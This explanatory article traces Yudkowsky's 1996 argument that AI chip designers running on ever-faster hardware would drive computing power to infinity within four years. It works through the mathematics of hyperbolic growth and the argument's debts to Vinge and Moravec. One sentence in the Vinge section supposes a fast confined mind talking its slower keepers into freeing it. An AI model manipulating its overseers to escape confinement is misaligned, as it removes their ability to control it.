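# The 1996 argument that computing power would reach infinity in finite time

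## Moore's law, subjective time and two kinds of growth

Eliezer Yudkowsky, later known for his writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, put forward the doubling argument in November 1996, in e-mail postings and an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". For decades engineers had doubled the power of computers about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that computer programs would some day do a human researcher's work at a human's speed (human equivalence), and that these programs would run on the hardware they were designing. Each doubling of speed would then make the designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long. Two years, one year, six months, three months and so on add up to four years, after which computing power would be infinite. He called this process "recursive Moore's Law".

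The argument resembles the intelligence explosion, the mathematician I. J. Good's term for machines designing ever more intelligent machines, but it assumes less, because the machines only have to become faster than the people they replace, not more intelligent. Yudkowsky later retreated from the claim of a literal infinity. How quickly a technology can improve once its own products do the research is still an open question.

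The postings went to the Extropians e-mail list, which Perry Metzger had started in 1991, according to Max More (2001) in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*. More was president of the Extropy Institute, the organisation at the centre of the movement. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who celebrated "boundless growth". More's lexicon (2001), most of it from the early 1990s, defines "Singularity" as a point or short period in which development accelerates so much that nobody can reliably conceive of anything beyond it. More credited the word to the novelist Vernor Vinge. Hal Finney (1996) observed in *Re: Extropian Form Letter* that members used it in two ways. Some meant a literally infinite rate of progress, and others meant a horizon past which earlier people could not understand events.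 The doubling argument is a case for literal infinity. Yudkowsky was 17 when he made it, going by the birth date of September 11, 1979 in his *PS: Eliezer is only nineteen years-old!!* (1999), and had attended neither high school nor college, according to Encyclopedia.pub. On his website he now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

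### Moore's law as people understood it in 1996

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, or chips, which carry many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Putting more components on the same silicon, in the same package, lowers the cost of each, but past some number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore projected the trend forward ten more years, to 65,000 components in 1975.

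Ten years later, Moore slowed his forecast. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips and finer lines together explained a 640-fold increase. A further factor of about 100 came from "circuit and device cleverness", chiefly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface. Designers had little left to gain from such cleverness, so Moore expected the doubling time to lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

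The two-year figure comes from that paper. The origin of a second figure, 18 months, is less clear. According to Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), people began in the 1980s to describe the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. By the early 1990s they commonly applied it to the power of a microprocessor, and later in the decade to the computing power that a fixed sum would buy. By Moore's account, which Tuomi repeats, a colleague at Intel, the chip company Moore co-founded, arrived at 18 months by combining the two-year rule with the rise in clock frequency, the rate at which a chip steps through its operations. If a chip has more components and also runs faster, its performance should double in less than two years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law* identifies the colleague as David House, an Intel executive. "I never said 18 months," Moore said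 in September 1997, in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, and he put the pace at the time at about two years.

Doubling times of two years and 18 months both circulated on the Extropians list. On November 18, Michael Lorrey (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, answered a version in which Yudkowsky had computer power doubling every two years and reaching infinity after four. Lorrey corrected the doubling time to 18 months. Ten days later, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, used 18 months and had power reaching infinity after three years, but an outline of his that Finney quoted on November 30 has two years. In these exchanges, "power" meant roughly how much computing a machine does in a second, not how many components it has. The doubling argument depends on that loose reading, since a chip with twice the components does not by itself make a program think twice as fast.

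In 1996 the loose reading was reasonable, because smaller transistors also switch faster. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, called this an exception to Murphy's law, since shrinking the parts raises speed and lowers power consumption with little need for trade-offs. The doubling time depends on what one measures. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* gives 1.5 years, the popular figure, for the computing capacity of personal computers between 1975 and 2009. Mollick (2006) found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. Tuomi counted transistors on Intel's processors and got about 22 months for the first decade and closer to 33 after the 80386 family of the 1980s. The trend in raw speed lasted less than another decade. Hackaday's *Exponential Growth in Linear Time* (2015) recounts how clock frequency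 levelled off after 2004, and how programs that run as a single sequence of steps have gained only modestly since.

The doubling argument depends less on the exact doubling time than on what produces the doublings. Moore's law describes what engineers have achieved, which partly reflects the targets they set. Moore told Scientific American that it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies know they must stay on the curve to remain competitive and so work to do it. The two years or eighteen months are therefore how long the work takes people who think at human speed. Yudkowsky asked how long the same work would take engineers who think faster.

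### Subjective time

Calendar time is the time on an ordinary clock. Subjective time measures how much thinking a mind has done. The two hardly differ for human beings, but a mind that runs as a computer program would do more thinking in the same calendar time on a faster machine.

A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than a human brain would do a year's thinking (8,760 hours) in 8.76 hours, or from nine in the morning to about a quarter to six that evening. In one calendar year, it would experience a thousand subjective years.

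Extropians already knew the idea from discussions of uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. Robin Hanson (1994) worked out some of the social consequences in *If Uploads Come First*, an article in the movement's magazine, *Extropy*. He described, among other possibilities, uploads living 260 times faster than people, in bodies seven millimetres tall, under an artificial sun that rises and sets 260 times a day. The ordinary sun would be no use to them because twelve hours of daylight would last more than four subjective months.

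Yudkowsky's doubling argument changes "computers double in power every two years" to "computers double in power every two subjective years". The change makes no difference while humans design the computers. Once programs design them, two subjective years last two calendar years for a program running at human speed, one calendar year at twice human speed, and about 17 and a half hours at 1,000 times human speed.

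Finney pointed out that if everyone thinks and lives ten times as fast as before, progress may run ten times faster by the clock but no faster in subjective time. "We have just re-scaled the passage of time," he wrote. On his view, a slower onlooker would see a burst of progress, but the people taking part in it would notice nothing unusual about the pace.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its doubling time stays constant, as it does in every version of Moore's law. The quantity becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Something that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and a million times larger after twenty. After a century, the multiple has 31 digits.

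Real industries reach limits long before that. In his 1995 paper, Moore noted that semiconductors had made up about 0.1 percent of the world's economic output in 1986. On the same trend, they would make up 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025, and all of it by the middle of the century. "Clearly industry growth has to roll off," he concluded. Mathematically, though, exponential growth has no such limit and gives a value for every year, even when that value is absurd.

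In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks as the quantity grows, fast enough that the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. In the simplest case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The table compares two quantities that both start at 1 and take a year to double for the first time.

| Years elapsed | Exponential: every doubling takes a year | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
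|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.36 | 8 |
| 1.875 | 3.67 | 16 |
| 1.998 | 3.99 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 4 | no finite value |

The exponential and hyperbolic quantities both double in the first year, so an observer who checked only at the start and end of that year could not tell them apart. The hyperbolic quantity's twentieth doubling takes about one minute, while the exponential quantity's still takes a year.

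The last entry in the table may look like a trick, since it implies that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The time they take is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...

This is a geometric series, a sum in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, here one half. Adding the terms in order gives totals of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each new term closes half of the remaining gap to 2, so the totals never reach 2 but get arbitrarily close to it. This is what mathematicians mean when they say that the series adds up to 2. Algebra gives the same answer. If the sum is S, halving every term gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is the original series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 1, and S = 2.

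If the first doubling takes a time T, all the doublings together take 2T. Yudkowsky therefore calculated that computing power would reach infinity after four years if the first doubling took two years, and after three years if it took eighteen months.

A quantity that keeps doubling reaches infinity in finite time only if the intervals between doublings shrink quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Cutting each interval by the same proportion does that. If instead the first doubling takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the intervals still shrink towards zero, but their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., slowly grows without limit. A quantity with these doubling times eventually outgrows any exponential, but it is finite at every date.

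In the table, the exponential quantity after t years is 2^t, and the hyperbolic one lies on the curve 2/(2 − t). As t approaches 2, the denominator approaches zero and the hyperbolic value grows without limit. A point where this happens at a definite date is called a finite-time singularity. After that date the formula gives negative values, such as −2 at three years, which are impossible for a computer's speed. Such a curve must therefore stop describing real machines at the singularity, if not well before.

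The formulas differ in how fast a quantity grows at a given size. In exponential growth, the rate is proportional to the quantity itself, so a computer twice as powerful gains power twice as fast. In hyperbolic growth, the rate is proportional to the square of the quantity, so doubling the power makes it grow four times as fast. In the doubling argument, this fourfold increase is the product of two factors of two. One comes from ordinary Moore's law, in which each generation of chips improves on the last by the same proportion. The other comes from subjective time, because designers who run twice as fast do two years of work in each calendar year.

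That second factor disappears when time is measured by the designers' own clock. Every doubling takes them two subjective years, so they experience ordinary exponential growth. Infinitely many doublings would take them infinitely many subjective years, so computing power reaches infinity on a finite date only by the calendar outside the machine.

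## The argument as Yudkowsky stated it

Yudkowsky set out the doubling argument on the Extropians list on the evening of November 16, 1996, during a dispute about intelligence. He had written that smarter beings are better at inventing even smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Robin Hanson replied that this depends on how fast getting smarter becomes harder. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, each generation could take longer than the last to produce the next one. Hanson thought nobody knew enough to rule that out.

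Yudkowsky replied in four short lines. He first stated Moore's law with a doubling time of two years, then specified that those two years are subjective time. In the third line, he wrote that computer power becomes infinite four years after "computer researchers", meaning computers that do research, match human beings. In the fourth, he called this a singularity, which he believed was the mathematical term. He concluded that recursive Moore's law is enough to outpace a task's difficulty, however steeply it rises, without "enhanced smartness".

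The reply bases the argument on speed instead of intelligence. Hanson had doubts about making minds smarter, which nobody had done and whose difficulty nobody could estimate. Yudkowsky's machines need only faster chips, which human engineers had been producing for decades. If the machines' thinking time per calendar year grows without limit, they can finish any task that takes a finite amount of thought, which may include making a smarter mind.

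The next day Hanson objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and asked for "a bit more detailed argument" about the doublings. Another message to the list that evening answered the objection about smartness by saying that the scenario starts from computers already about as intelligent as people, and that speed alone is enough from there. The doubling argument therefore assumes human equivalence and describes only what would follow, without giving a reason to expect it. Hanson's request about the doublings was harder to meet, because designing faster chips might also become more difficult as the chips improve.

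### The four-year sum

The table begins when the designers reach human equivalence. Each doubling takes them two subjective years, so the calendar time is two years divided by their speed.

| Doubling | Designers' speed while they work on it (human = 1) | Subjective time it takes | Calendar time it takes | Calendar time since human equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
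| 2nd | 2 | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 2 years | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 4th | 8 | 2 years | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 5th | 16 | 2 years | 6 weeks | 3 years 10½ months |
| 10th | 512 | 2 years | 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours |
| 20th | 524,288 | 2 years | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes |
| 30th | 536,870,912 | 2 years | 0.12 seconds | 4 years less 0.12 seconds |

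The doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... calendar years, which adds up to 4. After any doubling, the time left until the end of the fourth year equals the time the doubling took.

The subjective column shows that the machines would need to be very fast, but not infinitely fast, to finish any particular task. Thirty doublings take the designers only sixty subjective years, so a problem that needs a thousand subjective years of one mind's thought would remain unsolved until the five-hundredth doubling. On paper that still falls within the four years, because every doubling does. But the machines would do better to stop improving themselves and start on the problem. After the thirtieth doubling, they would get through a thousand subjective years in about half a minute. Infinite computing power matters only for the claim that they could finish all tasks.

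The figure of four years also depends on when the designers upgrade. Yudkowsky assumed that they finish a whole doubling before moving to the new hardware. If they instead upgraded continuously, their work would speed up during the first doubling, and the total would fall to 2 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 2.9 years.

### The essay and its versions

Two days after the post, Yudkowsky (1996) announced in *Sites* that "Staring into the Singularity" was online. He said the essay was meant to show how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and that it offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The announcement did not mention doubling times. But on November 28, Yudkowsky sent the list his eighteen-month version of the argument and wrote that the essay expanded on it, so the essay must have contained some form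 of the argument in 1996.

Yudkowsky kept revising the page. The oldest copy that a commenter on the LessWrong page *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* could find was updated in 2000 and linked to the Singularity Institute, which was founded that year. By May 27, 2001 the essay had reached version 1.2.5. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) opens by asking what happens, if computing speeds double every two years, "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". The familiar wordings of the essay therefore come from 1998 or later, and only the list messages show how Yudkowsky phrased the argument in 1996.

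The fullest wording of the argument is in *Singularity*, a message of September 18 in which Hanson (1998) quoted a long passage from the essay, with cuts. He called it the closest he had seen to "a coherent argument for explosive economic growth".

In that passage, Yudkowsky began with the familiar trend of computer performance doubling every couple of years, which is the pace that "constant, unenhanced minds" achieve. At first, almost all the computing power on the planet is in human brains, so the total is roughly the power of one brain times the number of people. At the old rate of progress, computers reach human equivalence around 2035. From then on, the total is the number of humans plus the number of computers, and ten years later humans are "a vanishing quantity". For example, if machines start level with humanity as a whole and double their power every two years, after ten years they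 have 32 times as much as humanity, whose share of the total has fallen to about 3 percent.

So far the growth is only exponential, so computing power never becomes infinite. Yudkowsky then called this projection "very pessimistic", because computers get faster when "researchers and technicians find ways to make them faster", not by a law of physics, and some of those researchers could be computers. In his scenario, a group of human-equivalent computers takes two years to double computer speeds, then one year to double them again, then six months. "Six months later, the computing power goes to infinity." Those last six months contain all the remaining doublings, so the total is four years, as in the 1996 post. Starting from 2035, computing power would become infinite in about 2039.

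### How the later opening reaches 2021

Most readers know a shorter version of the essay's opening. Its question was in print by March 2000, when the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's Journal published a letter from Yudkowsky. In the letter, he asked what happens when AIs do the research, and answered with only the intervals: two years, one year, six months, three months. He counted himself among those who had "half-seriously speculated" that the function goes to infinity.

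Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, a blog post of October 11, copied a fuller version of the argument, which has three steps: computing speed doubles every two years, it doubles every two years of work, and it doubles every two subjective years of work. The 1996 post lacks the middle step, which makes the reasoning easier to follow because work is naturally measured in the worker's own time. Yudkowsky had also replaced "computer power" with "computing speed", which suits the argument better because a program gains subjective time only if it runs faster.

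In this version, Yudkowsky told readers to plug in current computing speeds, the current doubling time and an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and wrote that the numbers match in 2021. He gave no figures for these quantities, but those in his message of November 28, 1996 lead to the same year. There he put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second and current computers at 10^12, with a doubling every eighteen months. Computers therefore had to become 100,000 times faster to match the brain. That takes about 16.6 doublings, or 24.9 years, which from November 1996 leads to late 2021.

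By this calculation, hardware matches the brain in 2021, and computing power becomes infinite only later. In the same 1996 message, Yudkowsky expected the Singularity in about 2025, which allows three years of ever shorter doublings after the match. Later accounts sometimes treat 2021 as his 1996 forecast for the Singularity itself.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. With the two-year doublings that Yudkowsky used elsewhere in the same opening, the match would come in about 2030. The date of 2035 in the 1998 text comes from an older projection. In his letter to Dr. Dobb's Journal, Yudkowsky called that projection the most famous of its kind and "now obsolete, on both counts", meaning the rate of progress and the estimate for the brain.

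Matching the brain's raw power would also not be enough for human equivalence, because somebody would still have to write the program. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, a long web page on how a self-improving AI might develop, Yudkowsky (1998) conceded that nobody knew how much power such a program would need. Even a crude program might need a hundred times the brain's power, or one with human-level ability might need only a tenth. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, needing a hundred times the brain's power delays the start by ten years, and needing a tenth brings it forward by five.

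### The premises

Yudkowsky stated some of what the argument assumes and left the rest to the reader. To get from human equivalence to infinity in four years, four things have to be true:

1. AIs can do everything that human chip designers do, equally well and, at first, equally fast.
2. Every doubling takes them two subjective years, no matter how many came before it.
3. Thinking is the only part of the work that takes time.
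4. No limit stops the doublings.

Matching human designers means matching the whole industry that achieved the two-year doubling time, so one AI with the ability of one engineer would not be enough. The "group" of computers in the essay has to be as large as the human workforce, have all its skills, and replace it completely. Yudkowsky wrote that "some of the scientists and technicians" might be computers, but any work still done by humans would continue at human speed.

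Yudkowsky extrapolated from the historical record when he assumed that each doubling takes the same effort. Engineers had kept up a fairly steady pace for decades, and he supposed that their successors would keep the same pace as measured in their own subjective time. In the terms of the later debate, he set the effort ratio (how many times more research effort each doubling needs than the one before it) at exactly 1. Hanson's doubt about intelligence also applies to chips, which may get harder to improve as they get better.

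The argument requires thinking to be the only input to chip development. The essay mentions technicians, and the two years of development include building equipment, making chips and testing them as well as designing them. If any of this work takes a fixed amount of calendar time, the intervals stop shrinking when they reach that length. The argument also requires that the designers can move to each new machine at once, and that a machine twice as fast makes them think twice as fast.

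Yudkowsky never put much weight on the absence of limits. In his message of November 28, he called his own arguments "totally implausible" and said they were too optimistic because "a dish of bacteria doesn't outweigh the world in 4 days". Bacteria would outweigh the world in that time if they kept doubling at their usual rate, but in a real dish they run out of food. By 1998, in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, he considered three outcomes. The process might reach infinity in finite time, go on forever instead, or die out at a level unimaginably far above human intelligence. A limit of that last kind would rule out the infinity but not the early rows of the table. If computers could become a million times faster than at human equivalence and no faster, and the other premises held, they would still reach that speed within the four years.

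### Faster minds and more minds

In the long passage that Hanson copied, Yudkowsky measured progress in two ways. He first counted minds, adding the number of computers to the number of humans, and computers came to dominate the total. He then switched to a group of computers whose speed doubles. Hanson could not tell whether the doubling time was supposed to depend on the computing power of the people and machines working on hardware or on that of all humanity.

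Suppose a thousand engineers need two years to develop a chip. If they all think twice as fast, they can finish in one year, provided nothing but thinking takes time. Two thousand engineers working at ordinary speed would finish in a year only if they could split the work evenly, and often they cannot, because one engineer needs another's results before starting. Doubling the number of thinkers therefore supports the halving of the intervals less directly than doubling their speed does, because it requires a further assumption about how the work divides.

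The word "power" in the 1996 post obscures this difference. A computer with twice the power might run one mind twice as fast or two minds at the old speed. If the extra power comes from more processors working in parallel, a single mind speeds up only as far as its program can divide the work among them. A program built like a brain might divide it well. As Yudkowsky noted in *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS*, a brain uses a few hundred billion neurons that run at only about 200 steps per second. But that would depend on the program, and it does not follow from the growth in total computing power.

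### Why he called the projection pessimistic

Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come soon, so he called a projection pessimistic if it put the Singularity too late. In the essay, he called the projection of growth from 2035 at the old rate "very pessimistic" because it left out computers that do research. He called the four-year version still "fairly pessimistic" because "it assumes that only speed is enhanced". He had made the same point in his 1996 bacteria comparison, where he added that his arguments were also too pessimistic, "because bacteria can't think".

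When Hanson posted the passage in 1998, Yudkowsky answered within three hours that the scenario ignored nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules), quantum computing, and increases in intelligence. He regarded intelligence as the most important part of his own work. In *SINGULARITY ANALYSIS* he illustrated the difference between speed and quality of thought by comparing six billion humans who know a trillion words with an AI that has heard only a hundred. He argued that if the AI has worked out the concept of a letter, the humans' greater experience does not help them.

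He also described there how an AI could keep improving its thinking without new chips. An AI that rewrites its own program more efficiently gets more intelligence out of the same hardware, and may then use that intelligence to make the program more efficient still. Because computing power increases only "after months of Moore's Law", software could improve much faster than the schedule in the table. The improvement could also stop, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck, if each gain in intelligence made possible only a smaller gain in efficiency. This is very close to Hanson's original doubt. Including quality of thought makes the projected growth faster, but it reintroduces the uncertainty that the speed-only version was designed to avoid.

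Yudkowsky had a reason to leave quality out. In his reply to Hanson, he called the scenario a "least-case argument", one that reaches a startling result even when the sceptic is granted as much as possible. He asked whether his readers would accept that the world in a million or a billion years would be unknowable to people of the present. He argued that anyone who accepts this disagrees with him only about how soon it will happen, and that calendar time is a poor guide to the pace of minds that can run faster. On the schedule in the table, machines that stopped improving after the thirtieth doubling would live through a billion subjective years in about eleven months.

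## What the argument took from Vinge and Moravec

In the four lines he posted on November 16, 1996, Yudkowsky referred to Gordon Moore's law but mentioned no other earlier thinker. But two older writers had already published much of what his argument relied on. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, had named the Singularity and predicted it within thirty years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had estimated how much computing a human brain does and when machines would match it.

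### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge came to the idea through fiction. In *Vernor Vinge*, a 2003 interview, he told Blaschke that the first story he sold in the United States, "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), was about amplified intelligence and hinted at how radically things might change. He first used the word "singularity" for this in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in Omni magazine as his first published piece on the subject.

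Vinge made the full case ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in computer hardware, citing Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Vinge also described an August 1992 workshop where most participants agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range.

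One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power. Another suspected that single neurons do much more computing than most people believed, in which case the computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap takes 20 years to close and the second takes 66.

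Vinge saw no reason why minds greater than human, once they were doing the research, would not create still more intelligent minds "on a still-shorter time scale". This part of his paper is the closest to the doubling argument, but he did not say how much shorter each interval would be. Computing power would reach infinity by a definite date only if the intervals shrank fast enough to add up to a finite time.

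Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit on prediction, "a point where our models must be discarded". He did not predict that any quantity would become infinite, and the "exponential runaway" he described would be finite at every date. Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, described a mathematical singularity to him as the point at which a function goes infinite, and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge replied that he had chosen the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

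He explained the choice more fully in *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), an interview that first appeared in Wired. He had been thinking of black holes, which let out only a few kinds of information. Most inventions have surprising consequences that people can still understand. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the present, he would grasp the modern world in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Vinge thought that people would be as unable as the goldfish to understand a world made by minds greater than theirs. A friend of his in robotics objected that someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence" would understand it. Finney's remark about rescaled time is similar, since in both cases things seem strange only to those who stay behind.

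Vinge acknowledged that the word "singularity" had been used earlier. He quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation in which John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing, spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity.

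I. J. Good had described such a runaway in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge quoted the passage in 1993 and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". In the interview with Blaschke, Vinge said he had "discovered" Good's paper and put his own 1966 story first, which suggests that he read Good only after having the idea himself.

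### Speed and design work in Vinge's paper

Two other passages in Vinge's 1993 paper bear on the doubling argument. In the first, he imagined a mind confined by masters who think a million times more slowly, and argued that over some years of its own time it would surely talk them into setting it free. The second passage counts against relying on speed. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman" and kept "strong superhumanity" for minds that think better. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

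Yudkowsky's designers are only weakly superhuman in this sense, however many times computing speed doubles. He could answer that they start at human level, and that human engineers, unlike dogs, have already improved chips. That is a good answer for hardware, but it does not support his wider claim that recursive Moore's law outruns any task "no matter how it scales up", because a task might need an insight that no amount of human-level thinking would produce.

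In the other passage, Vinge considered what would happen if the brain were far more powerful than Moravec thought, or if machines could not think at all. In either case, he wrote, the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Vinge therefore already regarded Moore's law as a product of design work that would slow down if the designers could not keep up. Yudkowsky relied on the same dependence but supposed that the designers speed up.

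### Moravec's estimate of the brain

To say when machines will reach human equivalence, a forecaster needs some measure of what a brain does. Moravec took his from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and because robot vision programs do some of the same work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out the calculation in its later form:

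1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
2. The retina handles about ten such images a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for one detection.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
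5. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The first four steps compare two things that do roughly the same job. The fifth assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and Moravec had no robot program to check that against. His answer also depended on how he measured the brain's size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that for *Mind Children* he had extrapolated by the number of neurons and got ten trillion operations a second (10^13). He switched to volume ten years later because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in the 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only 10^12, a hundredth of the total he got by volume.

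Moravec also tested the estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed Moravec equated with 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the near-equal match as support for the estimate. The support is weak because nobody had measured what share of Kasparov's brain went into the game.

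The figure is also for "very efficient programs" that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. It works out to only 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real neuron.

### When the hardware would arrive

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and used the falling price of computing to predict when computers would match it. He did this several times and got different dates.

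| Estimate | How he measured the brain | Operations per second | When the hardware would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations, compared with those in computer circuits | 10^12 | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | 10^13 | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010, a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
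| 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s |

The two dates from 1988 come from a single trend. The supercomputer costs 10,000 times as much as the personal computer, and the price of computing would have to halve every eighteen months to fall by that factor in twenty years. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives a somewhat slower long-run rate, a thousandfold gain every twenty years for most of the century, or one doubling every two years. Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, but his date for cheap hardware hardly moved because computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected.

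The first date was a good forecast of hardware. Moravec reported that in 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers, for about $6 million, into a machine that benchmarked at over ten trillion operations a second. The $10 million supercomputer he had predicted therefore arrived about six years early.

Some Extropians doubted that the trend would hold even that long. On November 18, 1996, Eugene Leitl replied to Yudkowsky's doublings, "We're in the saturation zone already". He expected one more jump from machines with many processors, after which progress would stall at the limits of chip-making until nanotechnology arrived. Moravec answered this kind of worry by pointing out that engineers had written many such warnings in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip approached three micrometres, although research laboratories already had solutions that almost no one had noticed.

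The two prices matter for the doubling argument because it needs a workforce of designers. Ten thousand artificial engineers would cost $100 billion at $10 million each, but only $10 million at $1,000 each. Even if the software were ready by the first of Moravec's dates, recursive Moore's law could hardly start then, but it would be cheap to start on the second.

### Yudkowsky's criticism in 2021

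In 2021 Yudkowsky criticized this way of predicting when AI will arrive, in an imaginary dialogue between Moravec and himself set in 1988. The fictional Moravec predicts human-level AI in about 2010, because supercomputers will match the brain by then. The fictional Yudkowsky replies that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Moravec's graph shows only the first, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the prediction unreliable.

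Yudkowsky also argued that the same method would give an absurd result if applied to energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI arrives when computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy differently, and he thought they use computation differently too. Neurons are slow, so a brain has to work in many parallel streams, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A skilled designer might therefore need far fewer operations than a brain uses, and an ignorant one might need far more, much as he had conceded in 1998.

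The criticism applies better to the method than to Moravec. Readers of the dialogue pointed out that the sentence about 2010 in *Mind Children* concerns hardware, and that elsewhere the book puts human equivalence forty years away, in about 2028. Moravec's other writings support them. In *The Universal Robot* he expected robots with most human abilities only between 2030 and 2040, after earlier generations with the competence of reptiles, small mammals and monkeys. In 1998 he wrote that AI research would have to wait until computing power became cheap, because it was unlikely that anyone would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available".

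Some readers defended the method. They argued that estimating the brain's computing power narrows one of the unknowns, even if it leaves the others open, and that critics ought to name a forecasting method that has done better. Moravec had adopted his approach in opposition to an older view, held by his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that existing computers were already fast enough and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Yudkowsky's three-factor account implies that Moravec and McCarthy were each partly right.

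They also apply to his own 1996 figures, which implied that hardware would match the brain in 2021, the year he wrote the dialogue. Moravec's 1988 figure would have put the match in late 2001 instead, and Moravec's 1998 figure would have put it in late 2006. Changing the figure doesn't change the interval between human equivalence and infinity, which is three or four years whenever it begins.

### Debts and resemblances

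The term "the Singularity" is the clearest thing Yudkowsky took from Vinge. He used it with the article and the capital letter, as Vinge did, on a mailing list whose own lexicon credited the term to Vinge. In the post that Hanson quoted, Yudkowsky also wrote that "the essence of the Singularity" was the ability of smarter beings to invent still smarter ones. Vinge had used the same phrase for superhuman intellect and for the runaway that follows it. Yudkowsky may well have picked up the phrase from reading Vinge, but it is too ordinary to prove that he did.

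Yudkowsky cited the hardware trend as Moore's Law, which he could have learned about from many sources. He used the same method as Moravec to estimate when computers would match the human brain, but his figure for the brain's computing power was 10,000 times higher, so he did not copy Moravec's number. Others were making the same comparison by then, as the 1992 workshop shows.

Yudkowsky also changed the meaning of "singularity" by using it in the mathematical sense, which Kelly had suggested to Vinge but Vinge had not taken up. To justify that reading, Yudkowsky needed a rule for how long each improvement takes once machines are making it, and neither Vinge nor Moravec had given one. Vinge gave no numbers for his "still-shorter time scale", and Moravec measured his trends in calendar time. Yudkowsky added the rule that each doubling takes a constant two subjective years, and derived the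 finite date from it.

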